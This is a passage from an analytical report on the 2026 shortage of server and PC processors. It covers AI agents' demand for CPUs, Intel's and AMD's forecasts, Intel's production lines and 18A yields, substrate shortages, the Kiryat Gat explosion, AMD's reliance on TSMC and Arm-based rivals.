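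Some clusters already have far more CPU cores per GPU than these servers. *SwarmX* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a cluster with several million CPU cores and nearly 1,000 GPUs, which runs coding, research and video-making agents. That is thousands of cores per GPU. Adiletta and colleagues give a lower count for the same work, nearly a million cores, which would be about a thousand per GPU. Many of those cores may do other jobs or serve models that run elsewhere, so the cluster is not a good guide to how many cores agents generally need.

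On at least one other cluster, however, agents' jobs were weighted towards GPUs. *Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents* (2026) reports that coding agents accounted for 29.1% of the CPU core-hours and 42.7% of the GPU-hours on FASRC, Harvard's research computing cluster. But scientists used these agents to launch simulations and train models, unlike a commercial service whose agents mostly write code or search for documents.

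The research shows convincingly that agents increase the workload on CPUs. It does not establish an industry-wide ratio, and Tan's remark about how that ratio is changing is a supplier's description of its own orders.

### How the growth forecasts rose

Forecasts for server processors nonetheless rose through the year.

| Date, 2026 | Source | Forecast growth in server CPU units |
|---|---|---|
| Late March | Nikkei Asia | Nearly 15% in 2026 |
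| 23 April | Intel | Double digits in 2026, with momentum into 2027 |
| 23 July | Intel | "Strong double-digit" in 2026 and 2027, with momentum into 2028 |
| 29 October | Intel, according to AlphaSense | More than 30% in both 2026 and 2027 |

Intel's April forecast of "double digits" was consistent with Nikkei's figure, since the term covers anything from 10% upwards. But Zinsner said in April that the outlook had improved over the previous 90 days, and in July he said it had improved again, according to Intel's *Comments from CEO Lip-Bu Tan and CFO Dave Zinsner* (2026) for the second quarter. The Chinese financial site Eastmoney also attributes the October figure to Intel's management in *英特尔：服务器CPU供不应求* (2026) ("Intel: server CPU supply falls short of demand").

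For every 100 processors delivered in 2025, the 15% annual growth in the first row would mean 132 in 2027, while the 30% in the last row would mean 169. These forecasts cover deliveries by the whole industry, not only Intel, and in a shortage deliveries depend on supply as much as on demand. Intel's management said growth would be higher still if the industry could make more chips, according to AlphaSense and Eastmoney. Part of the increase since April may therefore reflect better factory output.

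Revenue in Intel's data-centre division also rose, by 22% from a year earlier in the first quarter, 59% in the second and nearly 80% in the third. Martin reported that the third-quarter growth was the fastest in 15 years. The number of processors sold grew less than these percentages suggest, because the revenue figures also reflect price rises, a shift to more expensive models and sales of chips Intel designs for particular customers. Revenue from those custom chips more than doubled.

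In October Intel also estimated that the market for server CPUs could grow from $40 billion to more than $200 billion in five years, mostly because of agents. That requires growth of about 38% a year. If the number of processors grew by 30% a year for five years, it would reach 3.7 times its starting level, and average revenue per processor would also have to rise by about a third for the market to reach $200 billion. Intel's forecast for 2027 is better supported than its five-year estimate, because some customers have already made commitments for 2027.

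### Old servers and early buyers

Some of the demand came from replacing old servers and had little to do with agents. Large cloud companies commonly keep servers for about five or six years, so many of those bought during the pandemic were due for replacement around 2026. A new server can do the work of several old ones using less electricity, which frees power for accelerators. Since fewer new chips can do the same work, replacement alone would probably not raise the number of CPUs much, but it added orders when supply was already short. Intel reported growth among ordinary businesses as well as cloud companies in April, July and October, which suggests that demand extended beyond the largest builders of AI data centres.

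Rising memory prices brought other orders forward. A server needs processors and memory, so a company that expects memory prices to keep rising may buy its next servers early. Once it has secured the memory, it needs the processors right away, because the memory is useless without them. The early orders from Chinese server customers and notebook brands fit this pattern. Early buying shifts demand between quarters without increasing the total, so orders should later fall by about as much as they rose.

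### Duplicate orders and stockpiles

Because orders are easy to cancel, a buyer who fears a shortage may place the same order with several suppliers. Suppose a company needs 10,000 processors and orders that many from Intel, from AMD and through a server manufacturer, intending to keep whichever arrive first. The suppliers together receive orders for 30,000, but the company may cancel orders for 20,000 once the first 10,000 arrive. Duplicate orders can therefore distort both lead times and statements that demand exceeds supply.

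Revenue is a better guide to demand than orders, because Intel counts a chip as sold only when it supplies it to a customer. Revenue therefore excludes duplicate orders that customers cancel, but includes chips that they stockpile. The growth in data-centre revenue makes it unlikely that the demand was mostly duplicate orders, although customers may have been building up stock.

The belief that AI needs more CPUs helps Intel raise money from investors, and in August it sold $23 billion of new shares. But Intel also took a risk on that belief by raising its spending plans, because it would be left with equipment it could not fully use if the demand turned out to be temporary. In April it planned to keep its 2026 capital spending level with 2025, but by July it planned to spend more than $20 billion in 2026 and considerably more in 2027. Customers signed several long-term agreements with Intel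 for data-centre chips in the first quarter, including one with Google, and others followed in the second, although Zinsner's prepared remarks gave no volumes. Such agreements are stronger evidence of demand than ordinary purchase orders, but how much stronger depends on how hard they are to cancel.

By October there were clear signs of excess stock in PCs. According to AlphaSense, Intel told investors that PC makers were adjusting their inventories as sales to users weakened, and that the correction could last into the first or even the second quarter of 2027. That fits the reports of early buying in the spring. Intel saw no such correction in servers. It expected data-centre revenue to grow by around 15% from the third quarter to the fourth, and supply to stay tight throughout 2027 and into 2028. Buyers could still be holding stockpiles of server chips, because they have little reason to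 run them down until they are confident of getting more.

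## Intel's production lines and what 18A could relieve

Intel could not meet this demand just by running its factories harder, because its production processes are not interchangeable. In 2026 its Intel 7 lines were full, its Intel 3 lines were producing too few good server chips, and its 18A lines were new. The sources behind the DIGITIMES report expected 18A to relieve the shortage, but Intel does not use 18A to make Raptor Lake or the Xeon chips that were scarce in April.

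### Why Intel 7 was full

Intel 7 is an improved version of Intel's 10-nanometre process, and company executives still often use the older name. It is the last Intel process that does not use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography. Fab 28 in Kiryat Gat, Israel, is one of the plants that use it. Globes' *Kiryat Gat explosion proves costly for Intel* (2026) lists Raptor Lake laptop processors and the fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon (Sapphire Rapids and Emerald Rapids) among the plant's products. The newer Xeon 6 also needs Intel 7 wafers for its input/output tiles.

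A large server processor takes up far more of a wafer than a PC chip does. If, in round figures, a PC chip needs 2 square centimetres of silicon and the tiles of a large Xeon need 15 in total, Intel gives up seven or eight PC chips for every Xeon, before counting defects. Even a small increase in Xeon production can therefore take many PC processors off the market.

In July 2025, Intel told analysts that strong demand for Raptor Lake had already made Intel 7 capacity tight, according to *英特爾 (INTC) 2025 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2025), an earnings call transcript from the Taiwanese investment site StatementDog. Intel expected supply to improve as it made more of its newer products, such as the Meteor Lake PC chips and the Granite Rapids version of Xeon 6, whose main tiles are made on other processes. It planned to move customers off Intel 7 rather than add capacity.

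The plan suited the demand Intel expected. Zinsner said in April 2026 that six months earlier the company had expected only that unit sales of server processors would rise, but it now expected them to rise "meaningfully", according to AllMind's *INTC Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). New tools for an old process also need several years of sales to pay for themselves, and analysts expected Raptor Lake to disappear within the year. Intel's manufacturing division also lost about $28 billion between the start of 2024 and mid-2026, according to *Intel Posts Results, Losses Mount For Foundry Unit* (Lapedus, 2026). Intel did not give these as its reasons, but its shift to newer processes is consistent with them. EUV wafers grew from less than 1% of its output in 2023 to more than 10% in 2025, according to Intel.

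Intel started more wafers on Intel 7 in 2026. Zinsner said in April that starts were rising on Intel 7, Intel 3 and 18A, with larger increases on the latter two, which use EUV. In July Intel reported that its factories for all three processes had beaten their second-quarter volume targets. A factory can often increase output modestly by adding tools at the steps where wafers queue, which costs much less than building a new line.

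Some of Intel's extra supply early in the year came from finished stock, which it searched for older products and chips below their original specification that customers were willing to take. Zinsner said this had helped a lot in the first quarter but might not work again in the second, according to AllMind. First-quarter revenue was $1.4 billion above the middle of Intel's forecast, but these sales contributed to it, so the factories had improved less than that figure suggests.

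An analyst asked Zinsner how much more Intel could have sold in the second quarter with unlimited supply. He said only that the number "starts with a 'b'", meaning at least a billion dollars. One billion would be about 7% of the $14.3 billion Intel was forecasting for the quarter. His answer is the closest Intel came to measuring the shortage, though some of the unmet demand may have been duplicate orders.

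### Intel 3 and the shortage of substrates

Intel uses its Intel 3 process to make the computing tiles of Xeon 6, the processor it most wanted to sell to data centres. In April Intel said that Xeon 6 was in full volume production and that better yields and shorter cycle times on Intel 3 had raised the data-centre division's profit. Six months later, according to Martin, Tan listed Intel 3's yield and cycle time first among the limits on server supply and said both were still improving.

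The two statements are compatible, because Intel was delivering much more but demand was growing even faster. Its data-centre revenue rose from $5.1 billion in the first quarter to $7.3 billion in the third (Blackwood, 2026, *Intel’s Q3’26 financial results*), partly because it shipped more chips.

Cycle time is the time a wafer spends in the factory, usually several months. Suppose a factory starts 1,000 wafers a week and each takes 16 weeks, so 16,000 are in progress at once. If the factory cuts the cycle to 14 weeks, only 14,000 are in progress, and the other 2,000 come out early. Output then returns to 1,000 a week unless the factory also starts more wafers. Shorter cycles bring a one-off gain and a quicker response to new orders, while a higher yield produces more good chips from every wafer.

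Xeon 6 also needs a substrate that is hard to make. Its tiles exchange data through small silicon bridges embedded in the substrate, a technique Intel calls EMIB. In October, according to Martin, Tan said an industry-wide shortage of advanced organic substrates for EMIB was limiting output. The problem had been building all year. Intel said in January that substrate supply was under increasing pressure. StatementDog's *英特爾 (INTC) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026) records Intel telling analysts in July that shortages of packaging, substrates and memory, as well as wafers, were limiting its server supply, and that it expected supply to improve in the fourth quarter but still fall short of demand.

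Intel cannot make up for missing substrates with better yields. Suppose it has good tiles for 100,000 processors but substrates for only 90,000. Raising the yield by a fifth would give it tiles for 120,000, but it could still finish only 90,000. Intel is also promising EMIB packaging to other companies, with a newer version due to enter volume production for them in 2027. Those orders may add to demand for the same kind of substrate.

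Intel (2026) said in its July results release that it was spending more on substrates, equipment and clean rooms. Dominic Daninger of Nor-Tech, a Minneapolis company that builds servers for scientific computing, said he had not seen Intel's shortages ease much by then, according to *Intel CEO* (Kovar, 2026). His lead times were six to eight weeks, sometimes a little longer. That was shorter than the average of eight to twelve weeks reported in March, but it describes a single small buyer.

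### How a better yield becomes more chips

For defects that fall at random, the yield is

Y = exp(−A × D)

where A is the chip's area and D the defect rate. The table shows what happens when a factory halves its defects from 0.4 to 0.2 per square centimetre. Both defect rates are illustrative and do not describe any Intel process.

| Chip area | Yield at 0.4 defects per cm² | Yield at 0.2 defects per cm² | Increase in good chips per wafer |
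|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 cm² | 82% | 90% | 11% |
| 1 cm² | 67% | 82% | 22% |
| 2 cm² | 45% | 67% | 49% |
| 4 cm² | 20% | 45% | 123% |

Larger chips gain much more from the same improvement. The gains shrink as a process matures. For the chip of 1 square centimetre, halving the defects again, to 0.1, adds only another 11% more working chips, and removing every remaining defect would add 11% more. Better yield can therefore supply many extra chips in the first year or two of a process, but after that a chipmaker mostly needs more wafers.

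In practice, more large chips survive than the formula predicts, because defects tend to cluster. A chip with a faulty core may also be good enough to sell as a cheaper model with that core switched off, so the yield depends partly on what customers will accept. They accept more in a shortage, as Intel found when it cleared its stock in the first quarter.

### How 18A could help buyers of older chips

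A higher yield on 18A gives Intel more Panther Lake and Core Series 3 chips, but no additional Raptor Lake processors, which are made on Intel 7. Some PC makers can use the 18A chips instead, and each one that switches frees Intel 7 wafers for other customers.

Suppose, again with purely illustrative numbers, that Intel can spare 6,000 Intel 7 wafers a month for Raptor Lake, while PC makers want the chips from 8,000. If a quarter of those orders move to 18A processors, the remaining orders need only 6,000 wafers, and the shortage ends without any increase in Intel 7 output. But if Intel also moves 1,000 of the 6,000 wafers to Xeon, the buyers who stayed with Raptor Lake are still 1,000 wafers short.

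The yield also affects how many buyers are willing to switch to 18A chips. Intel pays for the whole wafer however many of its chips work, so a higher yield lowers the cost of each good chip and lets Intel charge less. Core Series 3 was meant for buyers who found Panther Lake too expensive.

PC makers adopted Intel's new 18A chips. Intel counted over 200 notebook designs with Panther Lake in January, and by July it had more than 400 consumer and commercial designs. Some buyers had little choice. Nikkei reported in May that one PC company had received some 18A chips in place of the older ones it ordered.

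Intel's accounts allow a rough check on whether this freed many Intel 7 wafers. The company separately reports client revenue from what it calls AI PCs, whose processors include a small AI accelerator. Raptor Lake has no accelerator, so its sales are in the rest of client revenue. In the second quarter, AI PCs brought in two-thirds of client revenue, or about $5.9 billion of $8.9 billion. AI PC revenue had grown by 26% from the first quarter, which implies about $4.7 billion of $7.7 billion in that quarter. The remainder, which includes Raptor Lake, was therefore close to $3 billion in both quarters.

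Revenue outside the AI PC range therefore held steady while revenue from the newer chips grew. Prices had risen, so Intel probably sold somewhat fewer of the older processors, but there is no sign that PC makers abandoned them. The comparison is only approximate, because the AI PC figure includes many chips that TSMC makes and the remainder includes processors for industrial and other devices.

Intel told analysts in July that client revenue had grown mainly because it sold a larger share of expensive processors and charged higher prices, according to StatementDog. If so, the new supply from 18A had by then affected which processors PC makers received more than how many they received.

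### Where the substitution fails

Cost was the first obstacle, which is why DIGITIMES expected most buyers to choose Arrow Lake over Panther Lake. Moving from Raptor Lake to Arrow Lake also frees Intel 7 wafers, but that relief does not come from 18A. Some versions of Arrow Lake depend on TSMC and others on Intel 3, which Xeon 6 also needs. The article's evidence therefore supports a smaller role for 18A in ending the shortage than its headline suggests.

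Panther Lake and Core Series 3 are laptop processors, so desktop makers cannot use them to replace Raptor Lake. Laptop makers can, but the new processor needs a different circuit board, new firmware and often different cooling. They must then requalify the product by repeating the reliability, software and radio interference tests that the old version passed. For a model already on sale, this can take so long that it is better to wait for the old chip.

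Makers of industrial computers have the least freedom to switch processors. Their customers may want an identical machine for ten years, because changing the processor can mean retesting or recertifying the factory equipment around it. Intel reported 130 designs that use its Series 3 chips for AI in robots and other equipment outside data centres. These designs show that industrial customers will take 18A chips for new products, but they do not help a manufacturer that has to keep delivering an old one.

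Even when PC makers do switch, Intel may use all the freed wafers for Xeon server chips instead of older PC chips. It said in January that it was giving data centres priority for its own wafers where possible. Since June, server chips have also used 18A capacity, because Intel makes the compute tiles of Xeon 6+ on that process.

### Two accounts of 18A in the same week

DIGITIMES reported disappointing 18A yields on 17 April, while Tan gave an upbeat account on 23 April. The two conflict less than they seem to, because the DIGITIMES report was probably based on Tan's remark in January that yields met the plan but fell short of what he wanted. Tan was then speaking of Intel's factories in general, and he described progress on 18A as steady, according to Intel. If the report was based on that remark, it repeated a three-month-old comment and left out that yields had met the plan.

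Both statements could also have been true on the same day, because one compares the yield with Intel's projections and the other with what Tan wanted. Engineers plan for low yields at the start of a new process. If Intel had planned for 60% in April, the factories had reached 65% and Tan wanted 80%, the yield would have been ahead of projections and still disappointed him. These figures are invented, because Intel keeps the real ones secret.

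Zinsner told analysts on 23 April that Intel would probably reach Tan's end-of-2026 yield target for 18A around the middle of the year, according to AllMind. But 18A was still expensive to run. Panther Lake earned a lower margin than Intel's average product, and Zinsner expected the manufacturing division to need several more quarters to reach a normal margin on it. DIGITIMES reported only that yields were disappointing, which was already out of date as a guide to where supply was heading.

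### What 18A delivered after April

The table shows four quarters of results for Intel Foundry, Intel's manufacturing division. The figures in the last row come from Blackwood and from Hsiao (2026), in *Intel slashes 18A costs by 40% as foundry posts US$1.9 billion loss*. The rest come from Intel.

| Results published | Foundry revenue in the quarter | Foundry operating loss | Reported progress on 18A |
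|---|---|---|---|
| 22 January | $4.5 billion | $2.5 billion | Yields improving steadily, first Panther Lake chips shipping |
| 23 April | $5.4 billion | $2.4 billion | Yields ahead of internal projections |
| 23 July | $5.8 billion | $2.1 billion | Output about 25% above target and up more than 50% in a quarter |
| 29 October | $6.7 billion | $1.9 billion | Costs down 40% |

Intel's foundry revenue grew by almost half in three quarters. Nearly all of it comes from Intel's own product divisions, which pay for wafers and packaging, so it is a fair guide to factory output. It probably overstates the growth in the number of wafers, because a rising share of them were made on newer, more expensive processes.

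In July Intel also said that yields so far in the third quarter were above the targets it had set in March. The only published figure for the yield itself comes from John Vinh, an analyst at KeyBanc Capital Markets, who wrote that the 18A yield had risen from 65% to 85% in a quarter, as Lapedus reported. That would mean 31% more good chips from each wafer and, under the formula above, a fall in defects of more than 60% in three months. A new process can improve that fast, particularly if engineers find and fix one large fault, but the speed is a reason to treat Vinh's numbers as estimates.

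Based on Vinh's estimate, a yield gain of 31% would explain most of Intel's 50% increase in output if Intel was counting good chips, and the factories would have needed only about 15% more wafers. If Intel was counting wafers, the number of good chips would have nearly doubled.

Zinsner had forecast in April that Panther Lake volume would be six or seven times as high in the second quarter as in the first. This could be consistent with the 50% increase in factory output, because the processor had only just gone on sale, so its first-quarter volume was small, and many of the chips sold in spring came from wafers Intel had started in winter.

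Costs fell more than the rise in yield alone can explain. Raising the yield from 65% to 85% cuts the silicon cost of a good chip by about 24%, but Intel said in July that the cost of its main Panther Lake model had dropped by roughly half since January, and it expected a further 20% drop by the end of the year. The rest could have come from yield gains in the first quarter and from spreading the factories' fixed costs over more wafers. The 40% reduction in Hsiao's October headline is smaller than the July figure and may describe the whole process instead of one product. Hsiao also noted that the savings were reaching individual products and the foundry business at different speeds.

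By October, 18A was no longer among the main limits on Intel's server supply. Tan named three that month: the yield and cycle time of Intel 3, the shortage of substrates, and an accident at the Israeli plant that makes Intel 7 chips. DIGITIMES' sources had been right that 18A would improve, but servers were still in short supply because their processors depended mostly on other production lines. PC demand was falling by then, so no one can say how much of the relief in PC supply came from 18A and how much from weaker sales.

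### Spending on new capacity

Better yields were the quickest way to get more chips, but a lasting increase required more tools. Intel spent $17.7 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, before subtracting subsidies and partners' contributions. In April 2026 it planned to spend the same amount that year.

Within that flat total, Intel could spend less on factory space and about 25% more on tools. Zinsner explained in April that the company had spent heavily on space in earlier years and now had clean rooms waiting for equipment, according to AllMind. Because the rooms were ready, the spending on tools could begin to raise output within 2026.

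By July Intel needed more space after all. It raised its spending plan, sped up work on clean rooms and ordered tools early. Long-term agreements with customers had reduced the risk. Zinsner said most of these ran for three to five years and set both volume and price.

Little of the additional money could ease the shortage in 2026. Intel had said in January that its capital spending for the year would serve demand in 2027 and later. Some of the increase went to 14A, the process after 18A, which Intel decided in the second quarter to prepare for high-volume production in 2028. Some also went to packaging, although wafer production received more, according to StatementDog.

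The share sale in August helped pay for the expansion. Martin gives the amount as $20 billion, while Blackwood describes a completed offering of $23 billion, exactly 15% more. Banks managing this kind of sale usually have an option to buy up to 15% more shares, so $20 billion was probably the initial size and $23 billion the total after the banks used that option. Tan said in October that the money was going into manufacturing capacity and that capital spending would rise significantly over the next several quarters.

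Intel had made another large payment in the spring that added no capacity, buying back a 49% interest in Fab 34, its plant in Ireland, for $14.2 billion. It used about $7.7 billion in cash and $6.5 billion of new debt. The plant is a key site for Intel 4 and Intel 3, which makes it very important for Xeon 6. TrendForce relayed Commercial Times' view that Intel was regaining control of its capacity and preparing for a surge in demand.

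Intel described the purchase as a way for its shareholders to receive all the profits of a plant that was "just now hitting its stride". Intel already operated the factory, so the purchase did not itself increase wafer production. It does give Intel a stronger reason to expand there, since the company no longer shares the plant's profits. But the price was equal to about 80% of what Intel had spent on buildings and equipment in 2025.

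### The explosion at Kiryat Gat

On 14 October an explosion at the Kiryat Gat site killed two workers and seriously injured a third. Globes reported that the neck of a gas cylinder blew out while workers were unloading the cylinder from a truck. Two days later Intel had still not said whether production was affected (Hsiao, 2026, *Intel silent on Israeli Fab 28 output after deadly blast*).

Intel gave its first estimate of the damage on 29 October. The factory had been shut for about two weeks, and Zinsner expected it to restart by the end of that week. He estimated the effect on the fourth quarter at about $300 million, but said this was preliminary because engineers were still checking which unfinished wafers they could use. Tom's Hardware's *Deadly Intel Fab 28 explosion causes two-week shutdown, to cost $600 million* gives $600 million as the lost revenue for the fourth quarter of 2026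 and the first quarter of 2027 together. The two figures agree if Intel expects to lose about the same amount in each quarter.

A two-week stoppage affects two quarters because wafers take months to finish. Wafers that were almost complete on 14 October would have become processors in the fourth quarter, and most of those that Intel could not start during the closure would have done so early in 2027.

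The estimate also gives a rough idea of how much Intel still relied on this old process. If the $600 million covers exactly two weeks of lost production, the plant normally produced $300 million a week, or nearly $4 billion a quarter, which is about a quarter of Intel's revenue. The true share is probably lower, since the estimate may also include wafers ruined during the stoppage.

Tan said the accident would reduce fourth-quarter shipments of 10-nanometre server processors, which include the scarce older Xeon generations. The $300 million equals about 4% of Intel's data-centre revenue in the third quarter. The same factory makes Raptor Lake, but PC makers were already cutting their orders, so a gap in its supply would have hurt them much less in October than in April.

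## AMD, Arm-based rivals and the queue at TSMC

AMD was the obvious alternative for buyers who could not get Intel processors, since its chips run the same x86 software. But TSMC makes both AMD's current processors and most of the world's AI accelerators. To sell more CPUs, AMD needed more wafers from TSMC, whose other big customers were also asking for more.

### How AMD gets its wafers

A chip company without factories gives its foundry a forecast, often more than a year ahead, so that the foundry can plan its lines, and places firm orders later. On an advanced node, the wafers then take roughly three to four months to process, and packaging and testing add several weeks. A processor that AMD sold in September therefore usually began as a wafer in the spring, and AMD had ordered that wafer even earlier.

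A customer that wants to reserve capacity for longer may have to commit to a minimum volume or pay part of the price in advance. The advance payment helps the foundry buy tools, but the customer takes the loss if its own sales disappoint, so the arrangement favours the richest companies. On AMD's first-quarter earnings call, an analyst asked whether AMD had secured enough memory compared with a larger competitor that had disclosed big prepayments. Su replied that AMD had enough to meet and exceed its targets (AMD, 2026).

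AMD ties up a lot of money in chips before it can sell them. It held about $8.5 billion of inventory at the end of June, according to StatementDog's *超微半導體 (AMD) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a transcript of the second-quarter call. The products AMD sold that quarter cost it $5.1 billion (AMD, 2026, results release), so the inventory equaled about five months of sales at cost. It includes accelerators and unfinished chips as well as processors ready to ship.

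AMD may be able to switch an order to another product on the same node before the wafer enters the factory, but it has little choice after that. The main exception is a computing tile used in both its standard fifth-generation EPYC server chips and its desktop Ryzen chips. AMD can wait until the packaging stage to decide which of the two to build with it.

### Which lines AMD shares with AI chips

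The table shows the process behind the computing tiles of AMD's main products, and some of the other chips that need the same wafers.

| TSMC process | AMD products | Other chips on the same process |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 4 nm | Fourth-generation EPYC, standard fifth-generation EPYC, most current Ryzen | Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell accelerators |
| 3 nm | Fifth-generation EPYC with the highest core counts, Instinct MI350 accelerators | Nvidia's Rubin accelerators and Vera CPU, Amazon's Trainium3 accelerator, many Intel Arrow Lake chips |
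| 2 nm | Sixth-generation EPYC (Venice), Instinct MI455X accelerators | Newest smartphone chips |

Reuters reported in February, in a story carried by RTÉ, that TSMC had prioritized AI chips and left limited capacity for CPUs. According to Wallstreetcn, Nikkei Asia reported that AMD had to compete with Nvidia and Google for foundry capacity. Neither report included wafer numbers. Competition for TSMC's capacity is a plausible explanation for the EPYC shortage, because Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators use the same family of manufacturing processes as AMD's standard server chips.

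AMD's processors also compete with its own accelerators for TSMC's 2-nanometre capacity. AMD has promised OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic enough accelerators to draw gigawatts of electricity, and the Helios racks that hold them also need Venice processors. But AMD had a financial reason to protect CPU supply. Its finance chief, Jean Hu, said in May that server CPUs were raising the company's gross margin, while the new accelerators would have a lower margin than the company average.

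AMD builds its processors from small tiles, some of which can stay on an older process. When asked in August about the difficulty of adding 2-nanometre capacity, Su said this design let AMD start production of Venice with fewer wafers on the new node. If half of a processor's silicon is made on an older process, for example, each 2-nanometre wafer supplies about twice as many processors. The older tiles still need wafers, but AI companies compete less for those production lines.

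### TSMC's extra 3-nanometre capacity

TSMC normally stops adding capacity to a process once it reaches the planned size, according to a Commercial Times article that TrendForce summarised in April. Customers usually move to the next process within a few years, so late additions may not have time to pay for themselves. But TSMC was raising its capital spending to expand N3, its 3-nanometre process. The newspaper attributed this to orders growing at the same time for CPUs and for the custom AI chips that companies such as Google and Amazon design for their own data centres.

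The expansion was less direct help to AMD than the article implied, because most AMD processors on sale in 2026 used 5- or 4-nanometre wafers. It could help indirectly if Nvidia's move from Blackwell to Rubin frees some of those wafers. It could also hurt AMD, because TSMC has previously converted 5-nanometre lines to 3-nanometre production. Intel stood to gain more directly, because buyers of Raptor Lake were moving to Arrow Lake, and many versions of Arrow Lake have 3-nanometre tiles.

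TrendForce's summary gives no date for the new capacity, but even converting existing lines takes months. TSMC's second Arizona plant, planned for 3-nanometre chips, was not due to begin volume production until the second half of 2027. Few chips from the new capacity are therefore likely to have reached buyers while the April shortage was at its worst.

### AMD's assurances and its shortages

AMD told Reuters in February that it could meet demand, citing its agreements with suppliers, including TSMC. That did not flatly contradict the distributor who reported long waits in China, because a late delivery can still count as meeting demand.

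AMD's later statements were closer to the distributor's account. In May, Su told analysts that the supply chain was tight. In August, when an analyst asked whether server CPU supply was constrained, Su said it was tight and had been throughout the first half of the year, because much of the demand was "unforecasted". That period includes February, so AMD's assurance had been too optimistic, at least for servers.

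Su also became more careful about what AMD could promise. In May she said that AMD had enough supply to meet and exceed its growth forecast. A company can do that and still turn customers away, because it takes its supply into account when it sets the forecast. In November an analyst asked whether AMD could sell more if it had more components. Su described AMD's work with suppliers on wafers, substrates, packaging and memory but gave no estimate of unmet demand, according to *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* (Kovar, 2026). Intel had said that its own shortfall was in the billions.

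None of these statements confirmed a shortage of Ryzen chips. By the third quarter, AMD was worried about having too many PC processors on the market. Su said that PC sales to users had slowed late in the quarter and that AMD was matching its shipments to those sales to keep customers' stocks from building up.

### AMD's results in 2026

AMD does not publish server CPU revenue in dollars. Its data-centre division also sells accelerators, so Su's growth rates for server processors are a better guide to server CPU sales than the division's revenue. The first-quarter figures come from AMD's (2026) results release and the call that followed. The third-quarter figures come from Kovar and from *AMD第三季度营收133.8亿美元同比增45%，数据中心营收增97%* (凤凰网, 2026), a report by the Chinese news site Ifeng. All growth rates compare with the same quarter of 2025.

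| Quarter of 2026 | Total revenue | Data-centre revenue | Growth in server CPU revenue | Client revenue | Forecast for next quarter's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $10.3 billion | $5.8 billion (+57%) | More than 50% | $2.9 billion (+26%) | $11.2 billion |
| Second | $11.5 billion | $6.7 billion (+107%) | More than 70% | $3.1 billion (+23%) | $13 billion |
| Third | $13.4 billion | $8.5 billion (+97%) | More than 100% | $2.9 billion (+7%) | $17 billion |

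AMD's server business grew faster each quarter. In August, Su forecast growth of more than 80% for the second half, and the third quarter comfortably beat that. Su had tied the forecast to additional supply arriving during the year. Since wafers take months to process, AMD must have ordered much of the third quarter's supply by the spring, around the time its chips were reported to be scarce.

AMD's forecasts for later years rose even faster. In November 2025 it expected the world market for server CPUs to reach about $60 billion in 2030. It raised this to more than $120 billion in May and to about $220 billion by August. These forecasts come from a company that sells the CPUs. In August AMD also expected its own server CPU revenue to grow by more than 70% in 2027, and by November it thought the figure could double, according to *AI算力爆发！AMD财报会* (2026) from the financial site Eastmoney (东方财富网).

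The forecast of $17 billion for the fourth quarter would put AMD's revenue above Intel's for the first time (Dina, 2026, *AMD earnings*). Much of the expected increase comes from Helios racks full of accelerators, so the revenue comparison is a poor measure of how many CPU customers AMD took from Intel.

### Why AMD could not take all of Intel's customers

Intel is so much larger in servers that AMD would have had to grow very quickly to fill the gap. The executive behind Nikkei's forecast of nearly 15% growth in servers said that Intel's capacity was growing by only a single-digit percentage. Of every 100 server processors supplied in 2025, about 60 came from Intel, according to the UBS estimate. If demand rises to 115 and Intel supplies 5% more, or 63, its rivals have to supply 52 instead of 40, an increase of 30%. They had already planned their wafer supply for the year.

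AMD's EPYC processors run the same programs as Intel's Xeons but do not fit the same motherboards, so a buyer who switches needs a different server and usually has to test it first. Cloud companies that already ran both kinds could switch new orders fairly easily, but a firm waiting for a Xeon to complete a machine it had already designed could not.

AMD did deliver many more chips. Su said in August that the number of server processors and their average price had both grown by double-digit percentages in the second quarter, with the number growing faster. Since revenue rose by about 70%, AMD shipped between 30% and 55% more processors than a year earlier. Some were older fourth-generation EPYC chips, which Su had said in May were still selling in large numbers.

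Mercury Research's count points to the upper end of that range. AMD's share of x86 server processors was 34.5% in the second quarter, up from 27.3% a year earlier, in a market that had grown by 20%, according to TechRadar's *AMD quietly grabs record share in servers and laptops*. On those figures, AMD shipped about 52% more processors and Intel about 8% more, so AMD supplied roughly seven of every ten additional processors. Intel's shipments were growing too, and AMD mostly won new orders that Intel could not fill.

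In a July presentation (AMD (2026)), AMD put its share of server CPU revenue at 46%, compared with 41.3% at the end of 2025. It also gained in laptops, where it reported record revenue in the second quarter. Su had already noticed weaker desktop demand in May, and AMD was planning for a double-digit percentage fall in worldwide PC unit sales in 2027. AMD therefore had only a few quarters to profit from Intel's shortage in client chips before the expected fall in PC sales.

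### Arm-based processors in data centres

Buyers' other option was to switch from x86 to Arm-based processors. The British company Arm licenses its instruction set and processor cores to companies that design their own chips. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have used them to design the server processors Graviton, Axion and Cobalt, respectively, which they install in their own data centres and rent out. Companies that run their own servers cannot buy these chips.

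A buyer of server CPUs can also turn to Nvidia, whose Vera processor succeeds Grace. Nvidia designed Vera mainly to accompany its Rubin accelerators but also sells it separately, for servers that run agents' tools. Arm announced its own server CPU in March 2026. It had until then mostly left selling chips to its licensees, and it now competes with them.

Su argued in May that even cloud companies with their own chip designs still bought many processors from AMD, because different jobs suit different chips. She had an obvious interest in saying so, but there is some support for her view. OpenAI's first custom accelerators would have been a good opportunity to switch to Arm, but Su said in November that the company had chosen AMD's fifth-generation EPYC as their host processor.

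Arm's share of server processors rose only half a percentage point in the second quarter, to a record 13.6%, according to Mercury. The true share may be higher. Nikkei's figure of 78% for x86 in 2025 would leave up to 22% for Arm and other designs, and Mercury warns that its Arm estimates are less certain than its x86 counts. Even so, a half-point gain during a severe shortage does not suggest that buyers are rushing away from x86.

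### Arm-based laptops

In PCs, Arm-based chips reached 15.3% of the market in the same quarter, also a record by Mercury's count. Apple's Macs, including the new low-cost Neo models, accounted for much of that share. Apple doesn't sell its processors to other companies, so PC makers such as HP and Dell have to buy Arm chips elsewhere, chiefly from Qualcomm for Windows laptops and MediaTek for Chromebooks.

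PC makers showed signs of moving towards Arm-based chips. Liao of Asus told Nikkei that about 30% of the company's Copilot PCs, a category of Windows machines with AI features, had Arm-based chips in March, up from about 20% at the end of 2025. An executive at a supplier to Asus, HP and Dell said its customers were spending more on Arm designs, partly because of the Intel shortage. But new designs take time to reach shops, and the Asus figure covers only one category of one brand's PCs.

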